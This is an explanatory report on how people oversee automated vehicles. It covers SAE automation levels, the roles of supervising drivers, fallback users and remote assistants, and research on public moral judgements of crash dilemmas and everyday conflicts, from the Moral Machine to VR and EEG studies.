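# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles: how people monitor and react to the car's ethical decisions

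## The people who oversee automated cars and the decisions they oversee

An automated vehicle (AV) is a car whose software does some or all of the driving. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, and in more capable versions it also monitors the road and determines how to respond. Companies sell these cars to private owners and run them as taxis. Many still depend on a person, in the driver's seat or in a remote office, who is supposed to notice when something goes wrong and intervene. Researchers who study human oversight of AVs ask what that person can see, what they can change, and whether it is fair to blame them afterwards.

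Some of the decisions these people oversee are moral. For example, a car that squeezes past a cyclist to save its passenger a minute puts the cyclist at slightly more risk. The person overseeing the car may think this is wrong, but whether they can do anything about it depends mostly on their job.

### Levels of automation and the job each leaves to a person

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the work between software and person. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while a person watches the road. At Level 3 the software does all the driving under limited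 conditions, such as on certain motorways below a certain speed, but relies on a person to take over when it can't continue. A Level 4 feature also works only under limited conditions, but it can bring the car to a safe stop without a person's help. A Level 5 feature doesn't need a person to take over either, and it can drive anywhere a competent human could. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for all of these levels, on the grounds that even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

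A level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 0 on the way home. It also describes the role the manufacturer intended for the person, whatever the person does, so someone who falls asleep at Level 3 still has the job of taking over. This matters when reading crash reports. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a review by Banks, Shaw and Large of the ethics of the driver's role, recounts the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, though that person was formally the driver throughout.

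At Level 2 the person is a supervising driver, who must watch the road and correct the automation at all times. Supervising drivers see what any driver sees, plus whatever the dashboard displays. They can brake or steer whenever they like, and the system is meant to give up control immediately. However, they have no guaranteed time to react. A Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to every event, so the first sign of trouble may be the car's own movement, and the time left to react depends on the traffic. One example is Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which opens to selected California owners in December 2026 and drives from one address to another, including through city junctions. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven, 2026) describes the driver as effectively "an arbiter, hands on and eyes peeled".

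A fallback user is the Level 3 counterpart, a person who may look away but must take over when the car requests it. SAE International compares their state of mind to that of someone who will hear a fire alarm without having been listening for one. Fallback users may therefore have seen nothing of the road before the alert sounds. They can then take the wheel and either drive on or stop the car. If they happen to be looking, they can also switch the system off without being prompted. The 2021 standard requires only that they get "sufficient time" to respond, while an earlier edition, SAE International (2016), required the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about seven or eight seconds' notice to resume driving well. Experts interviewed for 中国经济时报's *L3落地提速 高阶智驾迎来商业化实测攻坚* (2026), a Chinese newspaper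 report on the spread of Level 3, pointed out that the system usually hands over control where the road is most complicated, to a person whose attention is elsewhere.

Fallback users are at work in China. The Level 3 version of the Arcfox Alpha S, a saloon made by BAIC, has run in a pilot fleet on designated routes in Beijing since January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* notes that the approval set a limit of 80 km/h on three routes.

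Elsewhere the role has been shrinking. BMW has dropped its Level 3 option from the 7 Series because too few buyers wanted it, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). The option cost about €6,000 and worked only up to 60 km/h, whereas BMW's Level 2 system allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h. In China, Xinhua reports, citing official figures, that 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 features by July 2026. So the typical overseer of an automated car is an ordinary owner in the driver's seat who has to keep watching, and this will probably remain true for some years.

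That owner may not know which role they have. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, quote guidance in which the US road safety agency concedes that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system can look the same to the average driver. The two levels require different things of the person, but the car's behaviour doesn't reveal the difference when the system is working well.

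At Levels 4 and 5, the people on board are passengers, who have no part in the driving and don't have to watch the road. They may ask the system to disengage, but SAE International allows it to delay disengaging, and a passenger without controls couldn't take over anyway. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has no steering wheel or pedals. It began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). How much time passengers have to react hardly matters, since there is little they could do.

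Companies put an onboard safety operator in the car when they are still testing a driverless system or when their regulator requires it. The operator watches the road and takes over when necessary. Operators have the same view, controls and time to react as a supervising driver, but they do it for a living and may know well how the system behaves. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an interview study of 26 such operators, who had learned to brake or steer ahead of trouble and swapped advice about where the software went wrong. Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a safety driver in every car, so the state treats it as a chauffeured ride and not as a robotaxi, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). SAE International, by contrast, still classes a system designed for Level 4 as Level 4, not Level 2, when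 a test driver is present.

The last of these people, the remote assistant, advises a driverless car from elsewhere but does not steer it. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time from a distance. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over; the assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to carry on. The assistant sees only what the cameras send and can offer information, a new path or a new goal. The assistant usually has more time than anyone on board, because the car has typically stopped, or can't proceed, before it contacts the assistant.

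Companies and journalists often say "teleoperator" for both jobs, and SAE International avoids the related word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently. For example, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, cites five interventions by teleoperators of the company's robotaxis from US crash reports. It isn't clear from the term alone whether those workers gave advice or drove the cars remotely.

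Supervising drivers and safety operators are meant to be watching, and if they are quick they can stop the car from doing something they object to. The fallback user probably isn't watching. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 system requests a takeover when it nears the edge of its operating conditions or when something breaks, and responding to safety-critical, split-second events counts as normal operation. A Level 3 car that swerved towards one person to avoid another could therefore be working as designed, and it would not alert the fallback user. Remote assistants have a similar blind spot, because they are contacted when the software can't handle a situation, but not when it makes a bad decision with high confidence.

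### What counts as an ethical decision on the road

Many urgent decisions on the road are not ethically difficult. If another car cuts in front of an AV, for example, braking benefits everyone. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) call such situations ethically straightforward, however dangerous they are. In this report, a decision counts as ethical when people's interests conflict, so that the car's manoeuvre determines who bears the risk, delay or harm.

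The famous version is the crash dilemma, a situation in which every available action harms someone. Its ancestor is a puzzle that the philosopher Philippa Foot set out in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another; five men are working on the first and one on the second, and anyone on the track the driver picks will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it the trolley problem. The automotive version has a car that can't stop in time, pedestrians ahead, and perhaps a wall to one side that would kill the passenger. (The Moral Machine, an online survey, put dilemmas of this kind to the public.)

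Most people asked about the tram say they would turn it, so that one man dies instead of five. That is the utilitarian choice, the one that harms the fewest people. But if the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, most people say they wouldn't, even though one death would still save five. A deontological choice follows a duty or prohibition that holds regardless of how many people are harmed. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person's death as a means of saving others can turn the tram, because the one death is a side effect, and still refuse to push the man.

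Deontological rules can conflict, so calling a choice deontological doesn't determine what a car should do. Suryana and colleagues give protecting passengers as an example of a deontological principle. A rule against ever steering at a bystander would also be deontological, and in the case with the wall the two rules require opposite actions.

Crash dilemmas have drawn much of the attention, but several philosophers doubt they deserve it. Foot's tram driver knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas a car has only estimates and can usually brake hard. It will rarely if ever have to choose between one life and another. It constantly faces everyday conflicts, which are routine situations where safety, rules, convenience and other people's interests call for different actions but a crash is not certain.

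Suryana and colleagues built their study around one such decision. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting, 20 minutes away at the current speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty at the moment, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The car could stay behind the cyclist, and the trip would take 40 minutes if it did so the whole way. It could cross the lines and give the cyclist plenty of room, which is illegal and risky if someone comes the other way. Or it could stay inside the lines and pass close, which obeys the road markings but endangers the cyclist.

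The researchers showed this scene, as a video clip with a written description, to 18 specialists from universities and industry and asked what the road users would do and why. The specialists fairly consistently put safety first. They were more relaxed about the law, accepting that a car might break a traffic rule when strict obedience would defeat something more important. Efficiency and comfort also mattered but ranked lower. The specialists gave these considered opinions in an online questionnaire, not while in a hurry or riding in a moving car.

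The stakes of any one overtaking manoeuvre are small, but Suryana and colleagues point out that a manufacturer has to build a policy into every car it sells, while a human driver decides case by case. A habit of passing cyclists slightly too close is therefore a serious matter across a whole fleet. Everyday conflicts also unfold slowly enough for oversight to be possible. A supervising driver can see the cyclist from some way off and form a view about what the car ought to do, but in a crash dilemma there may be no time to do so.

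The car usually chooses a manoeuvre without moral reasoning. In one common design, the software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, scores each for the risk of collision, the rules it would break and the progress it would make, and follows the path with the best score. How the car treats the cyclist then depends on how heavily the engineers weighted crossing a line relative to losing time. In another design, a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of driving, turns camera images into a manoeuvre, with no such list of weights to inspect. In both cases, the overseer sees the car drift left over a yellow line and has to guess what caused it.

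### From expectation to responsibility

A driver supervising the car in the cyclist scene already has some idea of what it should do before it acts, which might be to wait. If the car instead crosses the lines to overtake, the driver is surprised, even if overtaking was the better decision. The driver then has a second or two to work out whether the car is making a mistake or merely doing something they wouldn't have chosen. Grabbing the wheel halfway through the manoeuvre may be more dangerous than either waiting behind the cyclist or completing the overtake.

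If the pass goes well, the driver may trust the car more afterwards, or less, and either reaction may have little to do with how reliable the car is. If a van comes round the bend, someone will ask why the driver did nothing, and whether the driver, the manufacturer or the engineers who set the weights should answer for it. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, it makes little sense to hold a person responsible for failing to stop a manoeuvre that they had no reason to expect and no time to prevent.

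Almost nobody has observed this sequence in a real life-or-death choice, because researchers cannot ethically arrange one. Studies rely on substitutes, each with a different weakness. A person judging a picture of a crash dilemma can take as long as they like. A driving simulator adds time pressure, but participants know that nobody can get hurt. On a test track, the car and its movements are real, but the pedestrian is probably a foam dummy. Ordinary manoeuvres on public roads are entirely real, so researchers have to keep them safe.

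## What people want the car to do and how they judge its choice

Researchers have mostly studied what people expect of a car by describing a crash dilemma and asking what the car should do. This method is cheap and gives clear answers, but respondents have nothing at stake.

### The Moral Machine

The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw two cartoon pictures of a driverless car about to kill someone, one where the car went straight and one where it swerved. Each picture showed who would die, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

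A session had 13 of these questions. One was random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics of the possible victims: their number, age, gender, fitness, social status and species (some were cats and dogs). The scenarios also varied in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Visitors preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared babies most often and cats least often. They tended to favour pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

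Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of the countries into three cultural clusters. Visitors from the first cluster, mainly North America and Europe, were more inclined than others to let the car stay on course. Those from the second, made up of East Asian and Islamic countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing law-abiding pedestrians. Visitors from the third, which covered Latin America and French-speaking countries, had stronger preferences for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Visitors from poorer countries were also more lenient towards jaywalkers. Most of these differences are in the strength of a preference rather than its direction.

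The 40 million answers are easy to overinterpret. They came from whoever found the site and felt like playing. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeat the common criticism that the site's questions are simplistic either-or choices in a game-like setting. Every death was certain, and visitors could not tell the car to brake harder. They also viewed the scene from above and were not part of it, whereas a supervising driver sits in the car.

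### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), three of the people behind the Moral Machine, had already found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that someone can approve of a car and still not want to own it. They ran six online surveys of US residents, paying each participant 25 cents. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When participants then rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85.

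Respondents were less sure that manufacturers would program cars that way, with a median answer of 70. So "expectation" can mean either what a person wants the car to do or what they predict it will do. Someone may want the car to save the pedestrians but predict that it will save its passenger. If it does save the passenger, they will disapprove without being especially surprised.

Approval also depended on how many people the sacrifice would save. In the second survey (451 participants), only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

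In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between crash algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 for the participant's own.

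Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people would like others to buy cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. A law could require cars to be programmed this way, but most participants disliked that idea. In the last survey (393 participants), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers conclude that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

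All these purchases were hypothetical. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they measured public opinion at the start of a new debate, and that it may shift. But the basic conflict is still a problem for oversight, because the owner of an automated car is both a citizen with views on what cars should do and a passenger whose own safety is at stake.

### Where the person sits

To separate these positions, *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) placed 184 people in virtual reality (VR) scenes. Each participant watched every scene as a passenger, a pedestrian in one of the groups at risk, or an uninvolved observer. Some saw a car with a human driver, and others saw a self-driving car. Participants watched both of the car's possible actions, with the animation stopping just before impact, and chose the more acceptable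 one. They had no control over the car.

In most scenes, the viewpoint had no detectable effect on the choice. In the statistical model, a participant had an estimated 84% chance of preferring to endanger one person on the pavement rather than two in the road, and a 71% chance of preferring to endanger a larger group of adults rather than a smaller group that included children. In another scene, almost everyone chose to steer the car and its two occupants into a parked van rather than hit two pedestrians.

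When a cliff edge replaced the van, opinion split almost evenly and people's viewpoint began to affect their answers. The odds of accepting driving off the cliff were about five times as high for observers as for passengers, and about three and a half times as high for pedestrians as for passengers. Self-interest apparently influenced answers only once the danger to the people in the car was obvious.

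In the scene with children, observers' confidence in their own answer averaged about 36 out of 100, whichever answer they gave. Pedestrians who made the more popular choice were more confident, averaging between 55 and 59.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to choose between saving one passenger and one pedestrian, using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In their first study, which had 609 usable answers, participants who imagined being the pedestrian chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who imagined being the passenger and 30.7% for observers. Most people in every group chose to sacrifice the passenger. Viewpoint changed the results by about ten percentage points, less than a five-second time limit did. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing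 preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* similarly reports that even among people who imagined being the passenger, most would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

About 69% of Frank's observers chose to sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian, compared with 23% in the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. Reversing which person the car was already heading for made no significant difference in a second study by Frank. Wording, pictures or the choice of participants might explain the gap between the surveys, but it is too large to treat either number as the public's view of a one-for-one choice.

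In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) had 189 people steer a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h, each alone in the car. A sound signalled that they had control, and when people appeared ahead, they had four seconds to choose a lane. The screen went black just before the collision. In 95.4% of the trials that set one adult against a group of two, four or six, participants hit the single adult.

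On a mountain road, participants had to choose between hitting a group of people and driving towards a chasm. They chose the chasm in 52% of trials when it saved two people, and in roughly 70% when it saved five or more. About 39% of participants always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, and 17% did so only when the group was large enough. The rest followed no consistent rule.

These drivers were far more altruistic than the survey respondents were about buying a car. However, they were in no physical danger, and Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation lacked real survival responses. The drivers were also alone, while a buyer has time to picture family members in the back seat. The 70% is probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast of what people would do on a real mountain road.

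Many of these choices conflict with official advice. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled out distinguishing between crash victims by age. It also said that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people, such as someone on the pavement. According to Bergmann and colleagues, the commission considered it incompatible with human dignity to expect people to sacrifice themselves. But about 90% of participants in Bergmann and colleagues' study saved a child over an adult, and in roughly 90% of the relevant trials they drove onto the pavement to hit one person there instead of several in the road. A car that strictly followed the German guidelines would therefore act differently from most of these participants, and somebody supervising it could easily mistake a deliberate policy for a malfunction.

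### Whether the format changes the answer

People might answer the same dilemma differently depending on whether it is presented as a written question, a cartoon or a VR scene. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers on the subject. In the classic trolley problems, people generally made the utilitarian choice more often in VR than on paper, though the size of the change varied a great deal between experiments.

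| Dilemma | Participants | Utilitarian choice in text | Utilitarian choice in VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the tram | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Diverting the tram | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| Pushing someone off the footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Pushing someone off the footbridge | 82 | 18% | 53% |
| Pushing someone off the footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |

One explanation is that VR draws attention to the consequences. A reader thinks about the act of pushing a man to his death, while someone in a headset sees five people about to be hit. But when one team made the five deaths more vivid, participants' choices did not change significantly, so this may not be the full explanation.

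Thin evidence suggests that ordinary screens fall somewhere in between. In a small early pilot, 89% of participants made the utilitarian choice in an immersive room, compared with 67% at a desktop computer.

The format seems to matter much less for traffic dilemmas. Pucci and Gagliardi describe two experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, that compared text with realistic 3D scenes and desktop screens with VR. Participants favoured the young over the old and tried to minimise harm in every version. This may be partly because a driver never has to touch anyone, so steering feels more like diverting the tram than pushing the man.

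This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the cheaper surveys, but it doesn't show that either format matches behaviour on a road, because VR scenes are artificial too. Critics cited in the review complain that bystanders stand motionless while others die, and that participants in one driving study steered with a keyboard and heard a tone when it was time to make a moral decision.

VR seems to change how the choice feels. In one of the reviewed experiments, 15 people faced the same accidents both as drivers and as passengers of a self-driving car. They were more upset and felt more responsible when driving. In ordinary traffic, with nobody's life at risk, they found being a passenger unpleasant. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but it suggests that people may want control most when the stakes are low.

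### The same choice by a machine and by a person

People hold automated cars and human drivers to fairly similar standards, but they demand somewhat more strongly that the automated car minimise harm. Kallioinen and colleagues found this in their VR scenes and again in an online study, in which 368 people judged short animations. In one animation, the car could save the pedestrians ahead by swerving into a freight train, which would endanger its own occupant. Observers became significantly more willing to accept the swerve from a self-driving car once there were two pedestrians in its path instead of one, but from a human driver only once there were four.

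Bonnefon and colleagues had found something similar in their fifth survey. Its 376 participants rated self-sacrifice as equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm chose it, with a median rating of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of the algorithm than of the driver, but even for the algorithm, average support was below the midpoint of the scale.

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) describes two online experiments in China on whether people want a machine to make the decision at all. The decision-maker was either "Mr. Y", an experienced driver, or a driving system of equal skill. Participants used a five-point scale to rate the decision-maker's permissibility, roughly how acceptable it was for that driver or system to be deciding. They did this once after reading about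 the dilemma and again after seeing the outcome.

In the first experiment, 254 people considered a scenario in which another vehicle rams the car from behind. The car will then run over two pedestrians unless it turns and kills a third. Participants rated the human driver 3.52 on average and the driving system 2.72. After seeing the outcome, they gave 3.53 to decision-makers who had killed one person to save two, and 2.19 to those who had stayed in lane and killed two.

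The second experiment (269 people) moved the scene to a cliff road, where the only way to save the two pedestrians was to send the car over the edge with its driver. Before the outcome, participants rated the human driver 4.00 and the system 2.27. When the driver survived and the pedestrians died, the human's rating fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the system's rose from 2.24 to 2.77. (One sentence in the paper calls the human's fall an improvement, which contradicts its figures.) Participants also felt more gratitude towards a system that saved the driver than towards human drivers who saved themselves. They felt more contempt, anger, disgust and fear towards a system that sacrificed the driver than towards a driver who chose to die.

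Dong and colleagues suggest that people see the car as the driver's property and expect it to protect its owner. A simpler explanation is that the driver and the driving system didn't face the same choice. A driver who stays in lane saves himself and kills two others, which looks selfish, but a system that stays in lane is saving someone else. If the car goes over the cliff, the driver sacrifices himself, whereas the system kills its passenger. The first experiment avoids this problem because the driver isn't one of the possible victims, and there the human scored higher.

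The paper also infers that people form their moral preferences only after seeing results, because the difference between the two choices appeared only in the second rating. But participants gave the first rating before they knew which choice the car would make, so that rating could not have shown a difference. The experiments do show that people's opinion of a decision-maker can shift by a full point out of five within minutes of a fatal crash. An overseer who was content to let the car decide may feel differently after a crash, which matters for blame as well as trust.

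### Whether crash dilemmas are worth asking about

The standard complaint about research on crash dilemmas is that they are too rare and artificial to teach us much about driving. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, add that emergencies arise only after mundane bad decisions. A dilemma that begins seconds before impact leaves those decisions out.

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the scenarios are unlikely, but point out that unlikely things will happen once there are millions of automated cars. Programmers also have to give the car some rule for these cases, even if the car never uses it. Bergmann and colleagues argue that having the car simply brake and stay in its lane, which some people think avoids the issue, is also an ethical position, since it means letting several people die when the car could have steered towards one.

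These replies address the rarity of the dilemmas but not their artificiality. Kallioinen and colleagues borrow a better reply from a later article by Bonnefon's team, which treats a dilemma as representing a statistical trade-off. Automated cars might reduce total casualties while pedestrians make up a larger share of the remaining victims. The software would then have moved risk from passengers to pedestrians, even though no car ever faced a choice between the two, and it is reasonable to ask the public whether that is acceptable.

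There is some evidence that people can reason about such trade-offs. Pucci and Gagliardi describe four experiments in which participants decided whether a car should swerve into a wall, risking the driver, or carry on towards five pedestrians, with varying chances of injury. Participants chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high. They also chose it more often after learning that other people had done so.

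The statistical argument is a good reason to ask voters and regulators about dilemmas. It is less helpful for understanding oversight, because a person in the driver's seat can't see a statistical trade-off and has to judge single events, such as whether the car passed a cyclist too closely.

### Judging everyday driving

Pflanzer and colleagues wrote scenarios closer to that experience. In one, a parent running late for the school run reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. In the other, a son is driving his disabled mother's cat to the vet. The researchers varied the driver's character, the driver's respect for traffic rules and the outcome independently, so each story had eight versions. They were testing the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, in which people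 judge an action by combining these three considerations.

274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Good character, obedience to the rules and a good outcome each raised the rating, and some of these factors changed how much the others counted. The researchers had expected utilitarians to care most about outcomes and deontologists about rules, but found no such difference.

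In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Veljko Dubljević, who led the work, takes this to mean that philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions and that the findings generalise. That goes too far, because only 37 of the 274 participants fell into the deontological group and the study could easily have missed a real difference. Philosophers are also an unusual sample, and Dubljević's team plans to test broader populations in several languages.

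In a follow-up study, Cecchini and colleagues showed ordinary traffic scenes to ethicists and lay people as text, video clips or immersive simulations. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on their ratings, while rule-breaking and collisions had less robust effects. The format changed the size of these effects in mixed ways, so the reassuring results about format in crash dilemmas may not carry over to everyday driving.

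The drivers in Pflanzer and colleagues' scenarios were all human, and an automated car has no character in the usual sense. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style (how it accelerates, brakes and behaves towards other road users) could play the role of character. If they are right, a supervising driver who has just watched the car tailgate for ten minutes will judge its next overtaking manoeuvre more harshly than the same manoeuvre by a car that had been driving gently. The manoeuvre itself would be no worse, but the harsher judgement would not necessarily be a mistake, since past driving is some evidence of what the software will do next.

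### The expectation an overseer brings

People agree most widely that the car should harm fewer people, but this principle is of little use in everyday conflicts. In the cyclist scene, the car has to balance risk to one cyclist against twenty minutes of one passenger's time. No survey comparable to the Moral Machine covers overtaking, so nobody knows how widely ordinary drivers agree with the specialists who judged that scene for Suryana and colleagues.

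Viewpoint matters most when the occupants are clearly in danger, and an overseer's role partly determines their viewpoint. Supervising drivers and fallback users share the passenger's risk, so they are the most likely to object if the car endangers its occupants to protect someone outside. A remote assistant is in the observer's position and may find the same decision acceptable, though perhaps without much confidence. These predictions extrapolate from volunteers in VR to trained people with jobs to keep, and they could be wrong.

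People in the same seat also differ. Some of Bergmann's drivers always chose the chasm and others never did, so no single decision by the car could have satisfied them all. Researchers therefore can't use the majority view to tell whether a decision surprised someone. They have to ask that person to choose before showing them what the car did, as those who record brain responses to Moral Machine pictures have done.

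## How the brain and body respond to an unexpected choice

Someone who has already decided what the car should do may be startled when it does something else. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for a user's reaction when an automated system does something unexpected, whether or not it was an error. The idea comes from aviation, where a pilot who misunderstands what the autopilot is doing may react too late or in the wrong way.

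### Surprise without a fault

*Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival accounts of automation surprise. In the first, it is a preventable lapse that happens because the operator trusted the automation too much and stopped paying attention, so better training or clearer displays should prevent it. In the second, it is a normal part of working with a complicated machine. The machine does something that conflicts with the user's expectation, which the user may not have been aware of, and the user then has to work out what happened.

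The latter, known as the sensemaking account, fits ethical decisions better. A supervising driver who is fully alert and understands the software well can still be surprised when the car crosses double yellow lines to pass a cyclist.

People can also be surprised when the car doesn't do something they expect, such as slow down for a pedestrian waiting to cross. Greater reliability won't necessarily reduce surprise, because someone who has seen the car behave the same way hundreds of times has firmer expectations. Some researchers therefore suspect that experienced users are more prone to surprise than novices.

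Dong, Wang and colleagues drove 20 people along a 17 km route near Eindhoven, mostly on motorways, to find out whether people are surprised when nothing goes wrong. A partition hid the human driver, and participants imagined that the car was driving itself. They sat in the back behind a dummy steering wheel that turned with the real one, and watched animal videos on a tablet. The driver changed lanes, overtook and slowed suddenly near a speed camera.

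In interviews afterwards, participants said that some technically correct manoeuvres had surprised them. They had felt the car move, looked up, and tried to work out the reason from the traffic. However, each person rode the route twice, and on one ride a wristband vibrated just before certain manoeuvres. The vibration warned participants that something was coming and probably hinted at what the researchers were interested in. The study shows that such surprises happen in ordinary traffic, but not how often.

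### How an event-related potential is obtained

Interviews depend on what people remember and can put into words, but electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, can pick up a reaction within a fraction of a second. The voltages arise when many similarly oriented nerve cells are active together. They are tiny, and the response to any single event is usually hidden by signals from other brain activity, eye movements and muscle tension.

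Researchers get around this by repeating the event many times. They mark exactly when it occurs, cut out the stretch of recording around that moment, and subtract the average voltage from just before the event, so that every stretch starts from the same level. Then they average the stretches. Activity unrelated to the event is as likely to push the voltage up as down at any moment, so it mostly cancels out, while the response to the event remains. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so averaging 100 repetitions reduces it to a tenth. The result is the event-related potential (ERP), the brain's average electrical response to that kind of event.

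An ERP looks like a wavy line, and researchers name its peaks and troughs, or components, by their direction and rough order:

- The N2 is a negative dip, typically about 200 to 350 milliseconds (ms) after the event. It tends to be larger when something conflicts with what the person expected, or when they have to hold back a response.
- The P3 is a positive peak from about 300 ms, and rare or unpredictable events make it larger. Researchers associate a P3 towards the front of the head (the P3a) with surprise, and one further back (the P3b) with something the person was waiting for.
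- The late positive potential (LPP) is a slower positive wave that also begins at around 300 ms but lasts much longer. Emotional pictures increase it, and it is larger when people report feeling more aroused.

One influential theory holds that the P3 and the LPP both reflect how significant an event is to the person, meaning how strongly it motivates them to approach or avoid something. But none of these components is specific to a single mental state. For example, the P3 also grows with mental effort, so a larger P3 doesn't prove that the person was surprised.

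People's brains also respond to mistakes made by machines. In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), de Visser, Beatty and colleagues measured these responses in people watching algorithms judge the direction of an arrow. One positive component of the brain response correlated with how much participants trusted the algorithms. It also differed between algorithms that were right 90% of the time and those that were right 60% of the time, although the more accurate algorithms' errors were rarer. Unlike the arrow task, a crash dilemma has no agreed answer, so any response to the car's choice must come from something other than recognising a plain mistake.

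### Disagreeing about who should die

*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine* (Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, 2025) recorded EEG from 34 licensed drivers in Germany, aged 19 to 34, while a supposed AI resolved crash dilemmas. In each trial, the participant saw a picture from the Moral Machine and pressed an arrow key to choose an outcome by gut instinct. After a one-second pause, another picture showed the AI's choice for 3.5 seconds, with a yellow arrow and skulls over the characters it had sacrificed. The participant then rated that choice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

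The program, which used no AI, agreed with the participant in half the trials (a congruent decision) and disagreed in the other half (an incongruent one). Each person saw 100 dilemmas twice, once with each kind of reply, in random order over two days.

Participants' choices mostly resembled those of the website's visitors. Participants rated the AI's choice as far more acceptable when it matched their own. The effect size was d = 3.28, meaning that the average gap between the two ratings was more than three times its standard deviation across participants, so practically everyone must have rated matching choices higher.

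Two brain responses to the AI's choice were larger when the AI disagreed with the participant: the P3, measured 322 to 422 ms after the picture appeared (p = .004, η² = .23), and the LPP, measured from 500 to 900 ms (p < .001, η² = .43). Each η² is the share of variation within participants that goes with whether the AI agreed, after setting aside differences between electrode sites.

These are respectable effects for an ERP experiment, but they are much smaller than the gap in ratings. On the same scale as the 3.28, the P3 effect is about 0.54 and the LPP effect about 0.85. If the effects are normally distributed across people, roughly seven people in ten would have a larger P3 for incongruent choices, and eight in ten a larger LPP, even after averaging about 100 trials of each kind per person. Asking participants whether they object to a choice would therefore be much more reliable than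 inferring it from their ERPs.

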